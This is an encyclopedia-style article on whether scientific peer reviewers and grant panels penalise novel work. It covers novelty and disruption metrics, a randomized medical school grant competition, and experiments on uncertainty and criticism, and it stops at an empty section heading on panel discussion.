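# Novelty penalties in scientific peer review and expert panels

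## What counts as a penalty on novelty

Scientists have long complained that reviewers for funders and journals turn down new ideas because they are new. Researchers test this complaint by looking for a novelty penalty, which exists when reviewers rate more novel work lower than less novel work that is otherwise comparable. Some studies find a penalty, while others find that reviewers rate novel work higher. The result depends a lot on what a study counts as novel and on the stage at which reviewers see the work.

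### Review before and after the work

Funders review proposals ex ante, when there are no results yet or only preliminary ones. *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023) describes how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did this as of May 2023. A few panel members read each proposal separately and scored its likely impact on its field. They also rated it on five criteria, including innovation and approach, which covered feasibility. The panel dropped the proposals with the worst average scores, then discussed the others and scored them again. The agency funded from the top of the ranking until the budget ran out, with some exceptions. Innovation formally counted in a proposal's favour, but panelists could in practice give more weight to feasibility.

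Journals review work after it is done, which is called ex post review. An editor reads the finished manuscript and either rejects it without outside review, which is called a desk rejection, or sends it to a few outside specialists and decides after reading their reports. These reviewers can see the results, so they may doubt that the results are right or that they matter, but they do not have to guess whether the experiment will produce anything. Doubts about feasibility should therefore hurt novel proposals more than novel papers.

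### Measuring novelty

Most measures of novelty assume that new science combines existing knowledge in ways nobody has tried. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to proposals in a grant competition at a US medical school. A librarian gave each proposal keywords from Medical Subject Headings, a fixed vocabulary of more than 26,000 terms for indexing papers in the life sciences. The researchers then calculated the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had never occurred together in PubMed, the main database of papers in these fields. A proposal with 12 keywords, about the average, has 66 pairs, so if 6 of them had never occurred together, the share would be 9%. Each proposal's final score was its percentile rank among all the proposals, based on this share.

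For published papers the usual raw material is the reference list. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, took 17.9 million papers and looked at every pair of journals that each paper cited. They compared how often papers cited the two journals together with how often this would happen if one shuffled the citations at random:

z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the expected count

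A score below zero means that the pair occurs less often than expected by chance. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*. Since a reference list yields many pairs, each paper has many scores. Uzzi and colleagues used the 10th percentile of these scores to measure the paper's novelty, because it reflects the more unusual pairs, and the median to measure its conventionality. About 41% of papers from the 1980s and 1990s had a 10th percentile below zero, but fewer than 4% had a median below zero.

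A stricter version counts only pairs of journals that no earlier paper has cited together. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) checked pairs against the literature back to 1980 and gave each new pair a weight between 0 and 1, higher when the two journals were seldom cited alongside the same third journals. One example is a 2004 paper on an automated microscope method for tracing nerve cells. It cites 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine pairs were new, each joining *Nature Materials* to a journal in a field such as neuroscience or cell biology. Their weights added up to 8.99 out of a possible 9, which put the paper in the top 1% of its field. Of the papers published in 2001, 89% contained no new pair.

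These measures all detect unusual ingredients, but a paper can be original without them. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, a founding work of computer science, cites seven works of mainstream logic and mathematics. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) points out that it counts as conventional by the journal-pair measure. Authors also choose their own references, and nobody checks whether the cited works inspired the research. One could instead ask reviewers how novel a paper is, but their answers may mix novelty with other virtues. *SC4ANM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a review form from a 2022 machine-learning conference that asked for technical novelty and significance in a single rating, so reviewers could not use the score to record that a paper was new but unimportant.

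### Disruption

Disruption is the degree to which later papers cite a work without citing the work it built on. Let a be the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. Then

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

The score runs from −1 to 1. If 50 later papers cite only the new work, 30 cite both the new work and its references, and 20 cite only the references, D is 0.2, which would put the paper in about the top 1% of the literature. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96.

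In December 2025 Li and colleagues reported that novel papers tend to be less disruptive. Among 41 million papers, the more unusual a paper's journal pairs, the lower its disruption score tended to be. The pattern held across broad fields, periods and team sizes. Their explanation is that novel papers mostly carry an established idea into a new area, so later authors keep citing the established source too, whereas a disruptive paper replaces an idea within its own area. They also compared two versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the later journal article, in 2,461 cases. When the second version had more unusual references, it was less disruptive.

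That comparison rules out differences between authors but leaves another problem. Revised versions often have longer reference lists (one went from 11 references to 47), and a later paper is more likely to cite something on a longer list, which lowers D whether or not the ideas have changed. To address the worry about citation habits, Li and colleagues used a second measure of novelty, the greatest distance in meaning between any two fields among a paper's references, and again found a negative relation. But a maximum tends to rise as a list grows, so the second measure does not fully solve the problem.

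An earlier paper, *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (Lin, Evans and Wu, 2021), had found the opposite. In that study, 61% of highly atypical papers were disruptive, compared with 36% of conventional ones. It measured atypicality by a paper's median journal pair, whereas the 2025 study used the 10th percentile. A paper with an unusual median draws on disconnected sources throughout, as only 2.3% of papers did, while one with an unusual 10th percentile may be ordinary apart from a few odd references. Li and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier study, now say that it did not clearly separate novelty from conventionality. This may not fully explain the disagreement, because the earlier study reported that its conclusion also held with the 10th percentile for papers from 1970, and the two studies used different databases.

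Measures based on text add to the disagreement. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (Chaofeng Wu, 2025) used a language model to place 105,082 economics papers in a space where papers of similar meaning lie close together. Papers far from all earlier work were more likely to be disruptive, while papers in fast-changing areas drew more citations. The sign of the relation between novelty and disruption therefore depends on whether novelty is measured from a few references, the whole reference list or the text, so a penalty on unusual combinations is not evidence of a penalty on disruptive work. Reviewers could hardly penalise disruption directly, since it depends on citations that do not yet exist, and Lin and colleagues found that disruption scores typically take about ten years to settle.

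### Risk and intellectual distance

Risk is uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. It differs from novelty, though people often use novelty as a stand-in for it. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, describe James Allison, who had spent most of his career on antibodies that release the immune system's brakes so that it can attack cancer. By the mid-2000s other immune treatments had failed or caused serious harm, doctors were sceptical and drug companies had lost interest. Allison stayed with the same line of research, which was arguably the risky choice, and it led to an approved drug in 2011 and a Nobel Prize in 2018. Franzoni (2023), in the talk *Funding risky research*, remarks that many risky lines of work are risky because people have already tried them and failed. A project can also be new but fairly safe if it applies a reliable method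 to material nobody has examined. Azoulay and Greenblatt also distinguish risk from novelty, and report that the penalty on risk is larger in more novel areas of research.

Intellectual distance is how far a proposal's subject lies from the reviewer's expertise. Boudreau and colleagues measured it by comparing a proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's papers. Unlike novelty, distance depends on who reads the proposal. A routine thyroid study is far from a heart specialist's expertise, while a proposal that joins two subjects for the first time may be close to the expertise of someone who works on both. Researchers who ignore distance may mistake a specialist's severity, or an outsider's lack of understanding, for a reaction to novelty.

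### When a penalty is a mistake

A novelty penalty exists when reviewers score novel work lower than other work. It is a bias only if those scores are lower than the work deserves, and reviewers may have good reason to mark novel work down.

Suppose a panel can fund one of two projects that cost the same. The safe project has a 60% chance of producing a result worth 2 units of scientific value. The novel project will probably fail but could produce a result worth 40 units. A project's expected value is its chance of success multiplied by the value of success.

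| Project | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Novel, more hopeful estimate | 5% | 40 | 2.0 |
| Novel, less hopeful estimate | 2% | 40 | 0.8 |

A reviewer who scores likelihood of success will favour the safe project whether the novel project's true chance is 2% or 5%. Because the break-even point is 3%, that choice is right only if the chance is 2%. Few people can tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance by reading a proposal, so a panel could penalise the novel project and no one could show that it had made a mistake. Boudreau and colleagues concede that in their own experiment they could not observe the true quality of the proposals, and could not rule out that novel work has lower expected results.

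Reviewers seem to give a lot of weight to whether a project will work. Franzoni reports an analysis of 2,105 reviews for a Swedish funder in which technical quality had a weight of 0.60 in the overall score, compared with 0.27 for relevance to society. Technical quality is closer to the likelihood of success than to the value of success, though it is not quite the same as likelihood. She also quotes a review of a failed 2007 grant application by Katalin Karikó, whose research later made mRNA vaccines possible: "there is high likelihood, that these experiments, especially in vivo, will not work". This may have been a reasonable forecast, but it leaves out how much the experiments would be worth if they did work.

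Expected value can be hard to estimate because research sometimes proves useful in ways that nobody proposed. Franzoni and Stephan describe an early detector that physicists sank into the ice at the South Pole to look for neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. They placed it too shallow, where bubbles in the ice scattered the light they needed to see. The team then realised that the instrument was the most sensitive detector of exploding stars on the planet. A reviewer who had judged the project only by its main aim would have undervalued it. Such unexpected benefits are more likely in exploratory work than in, say, a review of existing drug trials, which is a reason to suspect that at least some of the penalty on novel proposals is a bias.

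### Errors that reviewers see and errors they do not

Reviewers make a false negative when they reject work that is correct or valuable, and a false positive when they accept work that is neither. A funder that wants large discoveries has to tolerate many false positives. On the more optimistic figures above, twenty safe projects would yield about twelve successes worth 24 in total. Twenty novel projects would yield one success on average, worth 40, with a 36% chance that all twenty would fail. An official who backed the novel projects would have at least nineteen failures to explain in most years, even though backing them was the better policy.

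False negatives seldom embarrass anyone because they are hard to observe. According to Stephan and Franzoni, the NIH does not make unfunded proposals available to outside researchers, so they cannot check what became of the ideas. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists drop between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject, and a dropped project leaves no result to compare with the reviewers' forecast. Journals offer better evidence, since authors can send a rejected manuscript elsewhere and its later citations are public. But even there, the well-known cases of mistaken rejection involve scientists who persisted until they were proved right. We cannot tell from these cases how many others gave up on good ideas, or how many rejected ideas were wrong.

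## A medical school grant competition with randomly assigned reviewers

Boudreau and colleagues applied their measures of novelty and intellectual distance, described above, in a real grant competition where they randomly assigned reviewers to proposals. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Random assignment makes the finding about expertise fairly secure but provides much less support for the finding about novelty.

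### How the competition worked

The competition took place at a large US medical school that wanted new approaches to a disease of the hormone system. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), a working paper on the same experiment, quotes a scoring question that refers to type 1 diabetes. The university's president emailed the medical school and the wider university to ask for ideas. Applicants described a hypothesis or an approach in about six pages on average, rather than writing a full grant proposal. Because the format was short, they did not have to supply preliminary data, a requirement that could have put novel ideas at a disadvantage. The school received 150 single-author proposals, 72 of them from inside the university. The twelve best won $2,500 each and shaped a second call, with $1 million in seed grants.

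The researchers invited 180 of the school's most productive faculty members to be reviewers, and 142 accepted. About a third had published on the disease, another third had written papers with someone who had, and the rest had done neither. The reviewers had 101 publications each on average, roughly ten times as many as the applicants.

The researchers split the proposals at random into ten blocks of 15 and randomly assigned each reviewer one block. This produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, or about 14 reviews per proposal. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them, applicants did not know who their reviewers were, and no panel met to discuss the scores.

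Reviewers scored each proposal's impact from 1 to 10. According to the working paper, the question was about the impact of research "that successfully addressed the questions or successfully followed the approaches" in the proposal. Reviewers therefore had to judge how much the research would be worth if it worked, regardless of how likely that was. They answered a separate question about how likely it was that someone could carry out the proposal. The average impact score was 5.7, and reviewers disagreed a lot. Differences between proposals accounted for only 26% of the variation in scores, while 19% came from some reviewers being more generous than others.

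### Specialists gave lower scores

Reviewers who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher on average than those who had (standard error 0.12, a measure of how far chance alone might have moved the estimate). Boudreau and colleagues then ranked all pairs of reviewer and proposal by intellectual distance. Scores rose by 1.10 points (standard error 0.19) from the closest pair to the most distant, on top of the gap between disease specialists and everyone else.

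The difference was 0.86 points (standard error 0.33) after the researchers adjusted for each proposal's average score and each reviewer's general severity. They adjusted for severity in case generous reviewers happened to work in distant fields, which would produce the same pattern. The difference grew steadily over the whole range of distance, with no sudden change for proposals very close to a reviewer's own work.

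In ordinary grant review, officials choose who reads each proposal, and they might send the weaker or more routine ones to specialists. Here reviewers were assigned at random, so it is reasonable to conclude that distance itself changed the scores. The effect is large for this setting. Scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after adjusting for differences between proposals and between reviewers, so one point is more than half a standard deviation.

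Specialists may also have judged the proposals better. When the researchers ranked the 150 proposals by the closest reviewer's score instead of the group's average, proposals moved by a mean of about 32 places. Much of this movement is probably noise, because one person's score would differ a lot from the average of 14 people's even if distance had no effect. The researchers therefore adjusted the scores for each specialist's general severity and for the effect of distance. Among the best proposals, the specialists' ranking then differed even more from the group's. The researchers take this as a sign that specialists notice differences other reviewers miss, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knew which proposals really were best.

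### The most novel proposals also scored lower

The researchers could study distance by comparing different reviewers' scores for the same proposal. A proposal's novelty is the same for every reviewer, so to study novelty they had to compare different proposals, which may differ in many other ways. They adjusted for each proposal's topic keywords, number of keywords, length, references and figures, whether it had an introduction, and the author's publications and citations. They had all of this information only for proposals from inside the university, which left 689 pairs.

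In this sample, going from the least novel proposal to the most novel was associated with a score 2.67 points lower, after adjustments. The estimate changed little when the researchers added more measures of the author's record or accounted for distance, but it almost disappeared when they removed all the adjustments.

| Adjustments | Change in score from least to most novel | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
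| None | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reviewer, topic, format and author's record | −2.67 | 0.64 |
| The same, with more measures of the author's record | −3.10 | 0.89 |
| The same as the main estimate, with intellectual distance | −2.80 | 0.64 |

The most novel fifth of the proposals accounted for most of the penalty. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose as novelty increased. Reviewers therefore seem to have welcomed some novelty and marked down only highly novel proposals.

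In the working paper, Boudreau and colleagues had found a novelty penalty across all 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs with far fewer adjustments. They measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that were new, which ranged from 0 to 47%, rather than as a percentile rank. After they adjusted only for the number of keywords and each reviewer's severity, proposals with a share 11 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) scored 0.24 points lower on average. They estimated that this difference would move a typical proposal down about seven places in the ranking of 150. On the same figures, going from 0 to 47% would lower the score by about one point, much less than 2.67.

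The scoring question makes the penalty more surprising. A reviewer who answered it literally would have scored the novel project in the earlier example above the safe one. The organisers had also encouraged "out of the box" ideas in their call, so reviewers who had seen it knew the school wanted them.

Reviewers may have let doubts about success affect their impact scores anyway. The working paper offers a partial test, because reviewers also scored feasibility. When the researchers adjusted for those scores, the penalty shrank by 23%. Novelty lowered feasibility scores only about a third as much as it lowered impact scores. Most of the penalty therefore does not seem to come from doubts about whether the work could be done. But a reviewer can think an experiment is easy to do and still expect the hypothesis to be wrong, and the feasibility question did not cover that doubt.

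### Three explanations

Boudreau and colleagues tested three explanations for these patterns: that reviewers were serving their own interests, that they judged unfamiliar work less precisely, and that expertise itself has limits that distort judgement.

Self-interest does not seem to explain why reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. They may have had some reason to favour their own area, because the winning ideas shaped a larger call for proposals and could bring attention and money to their field. Rivalry would fit the lower scores better, but reviewers protecting themselves from competitors would probably be especially harsh on the very closest proposals, and on close proposals that were also novel. The researchers found neither pattern. The effect of distance also did not vary detectably with a reviewer's seniority or gender. The researchers estimate that nearly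 all reviewers were harsher on closer work, and it seems unlikely that nearly all of them had rivals among the applicants.

But some of these tests are weak. The effect of distance differed by 0.38 points between the least and the most novel proposals, with a standard error of 1.06. This difference is not statistically significant, but the margin of error is so wide that the true difference could be as large as the distance effect itself. The experiment makes widespread self-interest implausible but doesn't rule it out in particular cases.

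Distant reviewers gave higher scores on average than specialists, but the spread of scores was the same. These results don't fit two possible explanations. If reviewers simply judged unfamiliar work less precisely, distant reviewers would make larger errors in both directions, which would widen the spread without changing the average. Reviewers might also dislike uncertainty and lower their scores when they are unsure, but then distant reviewers would have given lower scores than specialists.

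The result on averages is strong evidence against this explanation for the effect of distance. The result on spread is weaker evidence, because a sensible reviewer who knows little about a subject might give most proposals a middling score, which would narrow the spread. The researchers accept that dislike of uncertainty could still explain the novelty penalty, but they ask why reviewers would penalise the uncertainty that comes with novelty and not the kind that comes with distance. One possible answer is that a reviewer from another field can assume somebody knows whether an approach is sound, but nobody knows this about a truly new idea.

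The researchers favour explaining both results by bounded rationality, meaning the limits of expert thinking. Specialists notice more about a proposal in their field than outsiders do, and if its promise is easier to see than its flaws, most of the extra things they notice will be flaws, which would make them harsher. In the same explanation, reviewers misunderstand and undervalue a very novel proposal because they have to apply knowledge that does not fit it. Earlier research on experts in other fields had found that their judgement gets much worse outside the area where they learned it.

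This explanation fits all the main patterns, including the smooth effect of distance and the concentration of the penalty among the most novel proposals, but partly because it is flexible. If specialists had given higher scores, one could have said that they notice hidden merits. The analysis also used only scores, not written reasons, so it contains no direct evidence that specialists found more flaws or that anyone misunderstood a novel idea. Such evidence would have to come from what reviewers write or from experiments that change what they know.

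### How well the novelty result holds up

The main weakness of the novelty result is that it depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. Without them, the penalty is 0.25 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues report that the penalty generally grew as they added adjustments. They argue that the adjustments explain nearly as much of the variation in scores as knowing which proposal each score belonged to would. If so, an unmeasured quality of the proposals could explain little more of that variation.

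That argument is less convincing because there were so few proposals. At about 14 reviews each, the 689 pairs come from only about 49 proposals, and the most novel fifth would be about ten. The adjustments include indicators for individual topic keywords, and with so many adjustments and so few proposals, a model can explain most of the differences between proposals even if the adjustments have little to do with quality. The author's record is also an odd measure of quality here. In the main estimate, each additional publication went with a score 0.15 points lower, while citations went with slightly higher scores. Publication and citation counts are very closely correlated, so the model probably could not separate them well.

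The adjusted and unadjusted estimates may also come from different samples. The unadjusted estimate has a standard error of 0.20, which is about what all 2,130 pairs should give, whereas 689 pairs should give about 0.3. If the unadjusted estimate does come from the full sample, dropping the proposals by outside applicants could explain part of the gap between −0.25 and −2.67.

The margin of error around the main estimate may also be too small. Reviewers of the same proposal see the same strengths and weaknesses, so their scores are not fully independent evidence about novelty. The study's table notes describe standard errors that allow for some irregularities, but they do not mention grouping the scores by proposal. If two reviewers' scores for the same proposal still had a correlation of 0.1 after all the adjustments, the correct standard error would be about 0.97 instead of 0.64. The penalty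 would still be clearly different from zero, but at a correlation of 0.3 that would be doubtful.

In the working paper, the penalty was statistically significant in the full sample even without adjustments, which is somewhat reassuring. The results probably differ because the two versions measure novelty differently. A percentile rank compresses differences among the top proposals, where the share of new keyword pairs varies most and where the 2016 analysis found the penalty. A penalty that falls mainly on extreme cases would therefore be easier to detect with the plain share. The most novel proposals in this competition probably did receive a penalty, but its size is uncertain, and 2.67 points may well be too high.

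The penalty might be justified if novel proposals were simply of lower quality. The researchers ruled this out in 2012, but no longer did by 2016. Their remaining argument for bias was that novel projects should have more variable outcomes, so if reviewers were judging them correctly, scores for novel proposals should have varied more, and they did not. But reviewers can agree about an uncertain project. If ten people all think that an idea has a 5% chance of working, the outcome is uncertain, but their scores may be identical. The lack of extra variation does not show that the reviewers were wrong.

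The setting also limits how far the results generalize. All the reviewers were accomplished medical researchers at one institution, so even those furthest from a proposal's topic knew a good deal of biology. They individually scored short statements of ideas, whereas many funders ask for long proposals with preliminary data and have a panel discuss them.

### Later tests of the effect of expertise

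Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, tried to measure the effect of distance in ordinary grant review. They used 1,450 reviews that the American Institute of Biological Sciences organised for a funder between 2009 and 2012, covering 725 biomedical applications. Staff picked the reviewers for their expertise, and the reviewers knew who the applicants were. Each reviewer rated their own expertise from 1 to 5.

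The reviewers who considered themselves most expert were again the harshest. Across the full range of expertise, merit scores differed by 0.84 points on a five-point scale. But 90% of reviewers placed themselves in the top quarter of the expertise scale, so the figure is weak evidence about real outsiders. The effect was weaker for senior reviewers and for senior applicants. Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers may soften their criticism because of what they know about an applicant's record. Reviewers in the medical school competition could not do this because they did not see names.

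Boudreau and colleagues discuss contrary evidence from the economist Danielle Li, who found that NIH applicants were more likely to win grants when citations linked their work to that of committee members. Those citation links may reflect personal familiarity as much as shared expertise, and the committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together.

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, used a measure closer to intellectual distance. They studied 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and used a language model to compare each proposal with the reviewer's earlier papers. They divided the reviewers' scores into five ranks, with 1 the best. Specialists gave an average rank of 2.85 and other reviewers 3.01, so specialists were slightly more generous. Foundation staff chose the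 reviewers and may have sent specialists the more conventional or better proposals. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about cause than the medical school experiment, but it suggests that specialists are not harsher everywhere.

The Danish data give some support to the idea that specialists judge better. Among funded projects, specialists' scores predicted later publications and citations, while other reviewers' scores did not. Specialists' low scores were fairly accurate, but many of the projects they rated highest did worse than the scores implied. Franzoni and colleagues tested whether this was because specialists like novel projects, which fail more often. In the proposals submitted after 2015, they found that specialists had no general preference for novelty.

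Neither study repeated the comparison between novel and less novel proposals with randomly assigned reviewers. Some of the researchers behind the medical school competition later ran other experiments on how uncertainty and criticism change reviewers' scores.

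## How uncertainty and criticism lower scores in experiments

Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores, but could not establish why. Other experiments provide evidence about three possible reasons. Reviewers may dislike uncertainty, which new ideas usually bring. They may also give a proposal's faults more weight than its strengths, or worry that other experts will think they are too lenient. The evidence that uncertainty and criticism lower scores is fairly good. But none of these experiments compared more novel proposals with less novel ones, so they can suggest how a novelty penalty might arise but cannot show that one exists.

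### Dislike of uncertainty

In *The Bias Against Creativity* (2010, published in *Psychological Science* in 2012), Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo tested whether people who feel uncertain think worse of creative ideas, even if they do not admit it. In the first experiment, they told 28 people that they might receive extra money through a random lottery, and did not offer that chance to another 45. A pilot study with 82 people had confirmed that the lottery made people feel more uncertain.

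All 73 participants then took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to detect attitudes that people may not report. They sorted words into four categories (creativity, practicality, good and bad) with only two keys. In one round they pressed the same key for creative words such as "novel" and bad words such as "vomit", and the other key for practical words and good words such as "sunshine". In another round, creativity shared a key with good words instead. People sort faster when two categories on the same key seem to them to belong together. The score is roughly

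D = (average time with creativity and good on one key − average time with creativity and bad on one key) / standard deviation of the times

A positive score means a bias against creativity compared with practicality. The uncertain group averaged 0.15 and the other group −0.23, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. When the researchers asked participants directly how they felt about creativity and practicality, the two groups did not differ detectably, and both qualities averaged about 5.4 out of 7.

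In the second experiment, 140 undergraduates wrote an essay. Half were told to argue that every problem has only one correct solution, which the researchers expected to make them less tolerant of uncertainty. The other half argued that every problem has more than one. The students then took the same tests and rated the creativity of an idea for a running shoe whose fabric changed thickness to cool the foot and prevent blisters. Those who had argued for one solution rated it 5.06 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.76 for the others. The two groups' implicit scores also differed, at 0.07 and −0.16 respectively.

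The essay clearly changed the ratings, but it is less clear that it did so by making students dislike uncertainty. When Mueller and colleagues adjusted for implicit bias, the estimated effect of the essay fell only from 0.64 to 0.56 points, so implicit bias could account for about an eighth of it. Students in the one-solution group said they felt more uncertain about the shoe, but across all students, feeling uncertain had almost no correlation with the creativity rating (−0.01). Perhaps arguing for a single right answer just makes people more reluctant to call something creative.

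The rating also differs from a funding decision, because students judged how creative the shoe was, not whether anyone should make it. A reviewer can find a proposal very creative and still reject it. Other students had rated the shoe as highly practical too, so it was not an especially doubtful idea. Because participants rated only one idea, they might have marked down an ordinary shoe just as much.

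Lee, Chang and Choi (2017), in *Why Reject Creative Ideas*, got similar results with a different method. They showed 192 students at a Korean university one of three film clips, meant to cause fear, anger or happiness. Psychologists associate fear with uncertainty, and anger and happiness with feeling certain. The frightened students had an average implicit score of 0.08, compared with −0.15 for the angry students and −0.20 for the happy ones. They also rated two inventions, self-driving cars that communicate with one another and pavements that generate electricity from footsteps, as about half a standard deviation less creative than the other two groups did. Angry and happy students gave similar ratings, so a bad mood alone does not seem to be the cause. The results support the original finding, but Lee and colleagues did not measure how uncertain the students felt.

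Studies of hand movements have given mixed results. *Sticky tradition impedes selection of creative ideas* (Reis, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, each with 51 adults, in which people chose between a traditional and a creative use of an object. Their hands drifted towards the traditional use even when they chose the creative one. *The innovation bias* (Reis, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes four similar experiments, with 272 people in total, that compared products such as an ordinary car and a self-driving car. In these, people's hands drifted towards the innovative product. The researchers suggest that people feel less uncertain about an invention once someone has put it into practice. They also cite earlier findings that people like moderate novelty and dislike extreme novelty, which resembles the pattern in the medical school competition. But people's hands also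 drifted towards a horse-drawn carriage when the alternative was a car, so they may just have found unfamiliar things interesting.

A grant proposal is more like an untested idea than a product on sale, so the pull towards tradition is probably the more relevant result. But these participants were not experts, and nothing depended on their answers. Such experiments can show that a person's state of mind changes how they rate an idea, even when something unrelated to the idea caused that state. Mueller and colleagues suggest that institutions may put reviewers in a similar state by asking them to pick the single best option. That is plausible, but reviewers also have specialist knowledge, written criteria and more time. These could make the effect smaller, though specialist knowledge could also make it larger by giving reviewers more to doubt.

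### Greater weight on faults

*Conservatism Gets Funded* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) gives more direct evidence on how reviewers respond to criticism. It reports experiments inside two real grant competitions at a large US medical school. The first attracted 47 short proposals for using computation to solve health problems, with prizes of $500 or $1,000. The second attracted 50 proposals on the microbes that live in the human body, and five winners received up to $50,000 each. In total, 369 reviewers wrote 761 reviews.

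Each reviewer first scored a proposal alone, on a scale from 1 to 8 in the first competition and 1 to 9 in the second, with higher scores being better. Most then saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, that the researchers had invented but attributed to other reviewers. In the first competition, the invented scores were two to three points above or below the reviewer's own score. In the second, reviewers saw one of three fixed ranges (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9), which sometimes included their own score. Reviewers could then change their scores. A small control group saw only their own scores again, and none of them changed their scores.

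Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own reduced theirs by 0.76 points on average, compared with reviewers who saw a range that included their own score. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points. Lane and colleagues call this a negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than equally strong good news.

A reviewer who had given a proposal 8 could not be shown higher scores, and one who had given it 1 could not be shown lower ones. The full comparison is therefore partly between reviewers who rated a proposal very highly and reviewers who rated it very low. Lane and colleagues repeated the analysis with 430 reviews whose first score was in the middle of the scale, where reviewers could have been shown either higher or lower scores. The bias was harder to see among these reviews.

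| Reviews in the comparison | After seeing lower scores (standard error) | After seeing higher scores (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All first scores | −0.76 (0.06) | +0.45 (0.05) |
| Middle scores only | −0.63 (0.08) | +0.56 (0.06) |
| Middle scores, adjusted for first score and reviewer traits | −0.66 (0.08) | +0.50 (0.07) |
| Middle scores, comparing each reviewer's own reviews | −0.91 (0.16) | +0.51 (0.16) |

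Downward revisions are larger than upward ones in every row, but among middle scores alone the gap is small before adjustments and grows only after them. Judging by the standard errors, none of the three gaps for middle scores is clearly different from zero. It is quite certain that reviewers move towards other people's scores, but less certain that they move further down than up from the same starting score.

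Invented scores could also be unrealistic, so Lane and colleagues looked separately at 160 reviews in which the invented range contained the real average of the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers lowered 40 of these scores, raised 14 and left 106 unchanged. Revised scores would have pushed four proposals out of the top ten in the first competition and two out of the top five in the second. But these rankings used only about two reviews per proposal, so a single revision could move a proposal a long way. Rankings based on more reviews would probably change less.

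In the second competition, reviewers also had to explain why they had or had not changed their scores. When reviewers saw lower scores, 85% of their comments were about the proposal itself, such as its impact, methods or feasibility. This compared with 74% when they saw higher scores and 62% when the range included their own score. One reviewer lowered a score from 5 to 3 after seeing a range of 1–3, writing that the applicants had not explained how they would control for a major influence on gut bacteria and that the clinical impact would be minimal. Reviewers who saw higher or similar scores more often wrote that they were confident in their judgement or agreed with the others.

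Lane and colleagues conclude that criticism leads reviewers to look for weaknesses they had missed. The reviewers' comments fit that explanation, but reviewers who have just lowered a score also need to justify it, and the easiest way is to point to a fault. The comments cannot show whether reviewers found the fault before or after deciding to lower the score.

Giving more weight to a low score is not necessarily a mistake, because it may mean that someone has spotted a fatal flaw. A high score does not remove a flaw that the reviewer has already found. Lane and colleagues also suggest that reviewers may take severity as a sign of expertise, which would be reasonable if specialists are usually harsher, as they were in the earlier competition. To vary the apparent expertise behind the other scores, the researchers told some reviewers that the scores came from their own field and told the rest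 that they came from a different one. This made no detectable difference to the average revision, but upward and downward changes could have cancelled out in that average.

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, studied risk more directly. In many panels, most members score a proposal after listening to a colleague summarise it. The researchers imitated this online by having 605 experienced grant reviewers read made-up summaries of 300 to 400 words. Each reviewer scored one summary with no weaknesses and one with an added risk concerning the experimental approach, the lead scientist or both. In one example, a project's later stages could not go ahead if the first revealed serious side effects. The description of how innovative the work was stayed the same throughout.

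Most reviewers gave the risky proposal a worse overall score. The share was 65% when the risk concerned the scientist, 79% when it concerned the approach and 88% when it concerned both. Lower scores were appropriate, since the risk came with no extra benefit. But ratings of innovation also counted for less when the approach was risky. When the proposal had no weaknesses, each point worse on innovation multiplied the odds of a worse overall score by 2.24, after adjusting for the other ratings. When the approach was risky, the multiplier was about 0.85, so a better innovation rating no longer went with a better overall score. The multiplier for the work's significance fell only from 3.5 to 3.2. Once reviewers saw a problem with the approach, they seem to have stopped giving credit for innovation in particular.

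Gallo and Schmaling conclude that risks influence scores more than strengths do. But they varied only the risks, so they did not test whether a more exciting idea could make up for a risky approach. The summaries also described the risks precisely and the benefits vaguely, as a high potential to help patients. The researchers acknowledge that reviewers may have reacted to the more specific information. Real proposals may well have the same imbalance, because applicants can describe a method in more detail than a discovery they have not made. Only about 5% of the scientists they emailed completed the study, although the participants resembled NIH reviewers demographically.

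Gallo and Schmaling used a questionnaire on openness to experience as a stand-in for risk tolerance, and it did not predict reviewers' overall scores. Neither did reviewers' ratings of their own leniency. (Gallo and Schmaling report in the abstract that leniency did predict scores, but they seem to mean that reviewers who were harsh on one summary were also harsh on the other.) If dislike of uncertainty were the main reason for the low scores, we would expect more adventurous reviewers to be more forgiving. But the questionnaire is a loose measure of attitudes to research risk, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

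### How panel discussion can add to caution

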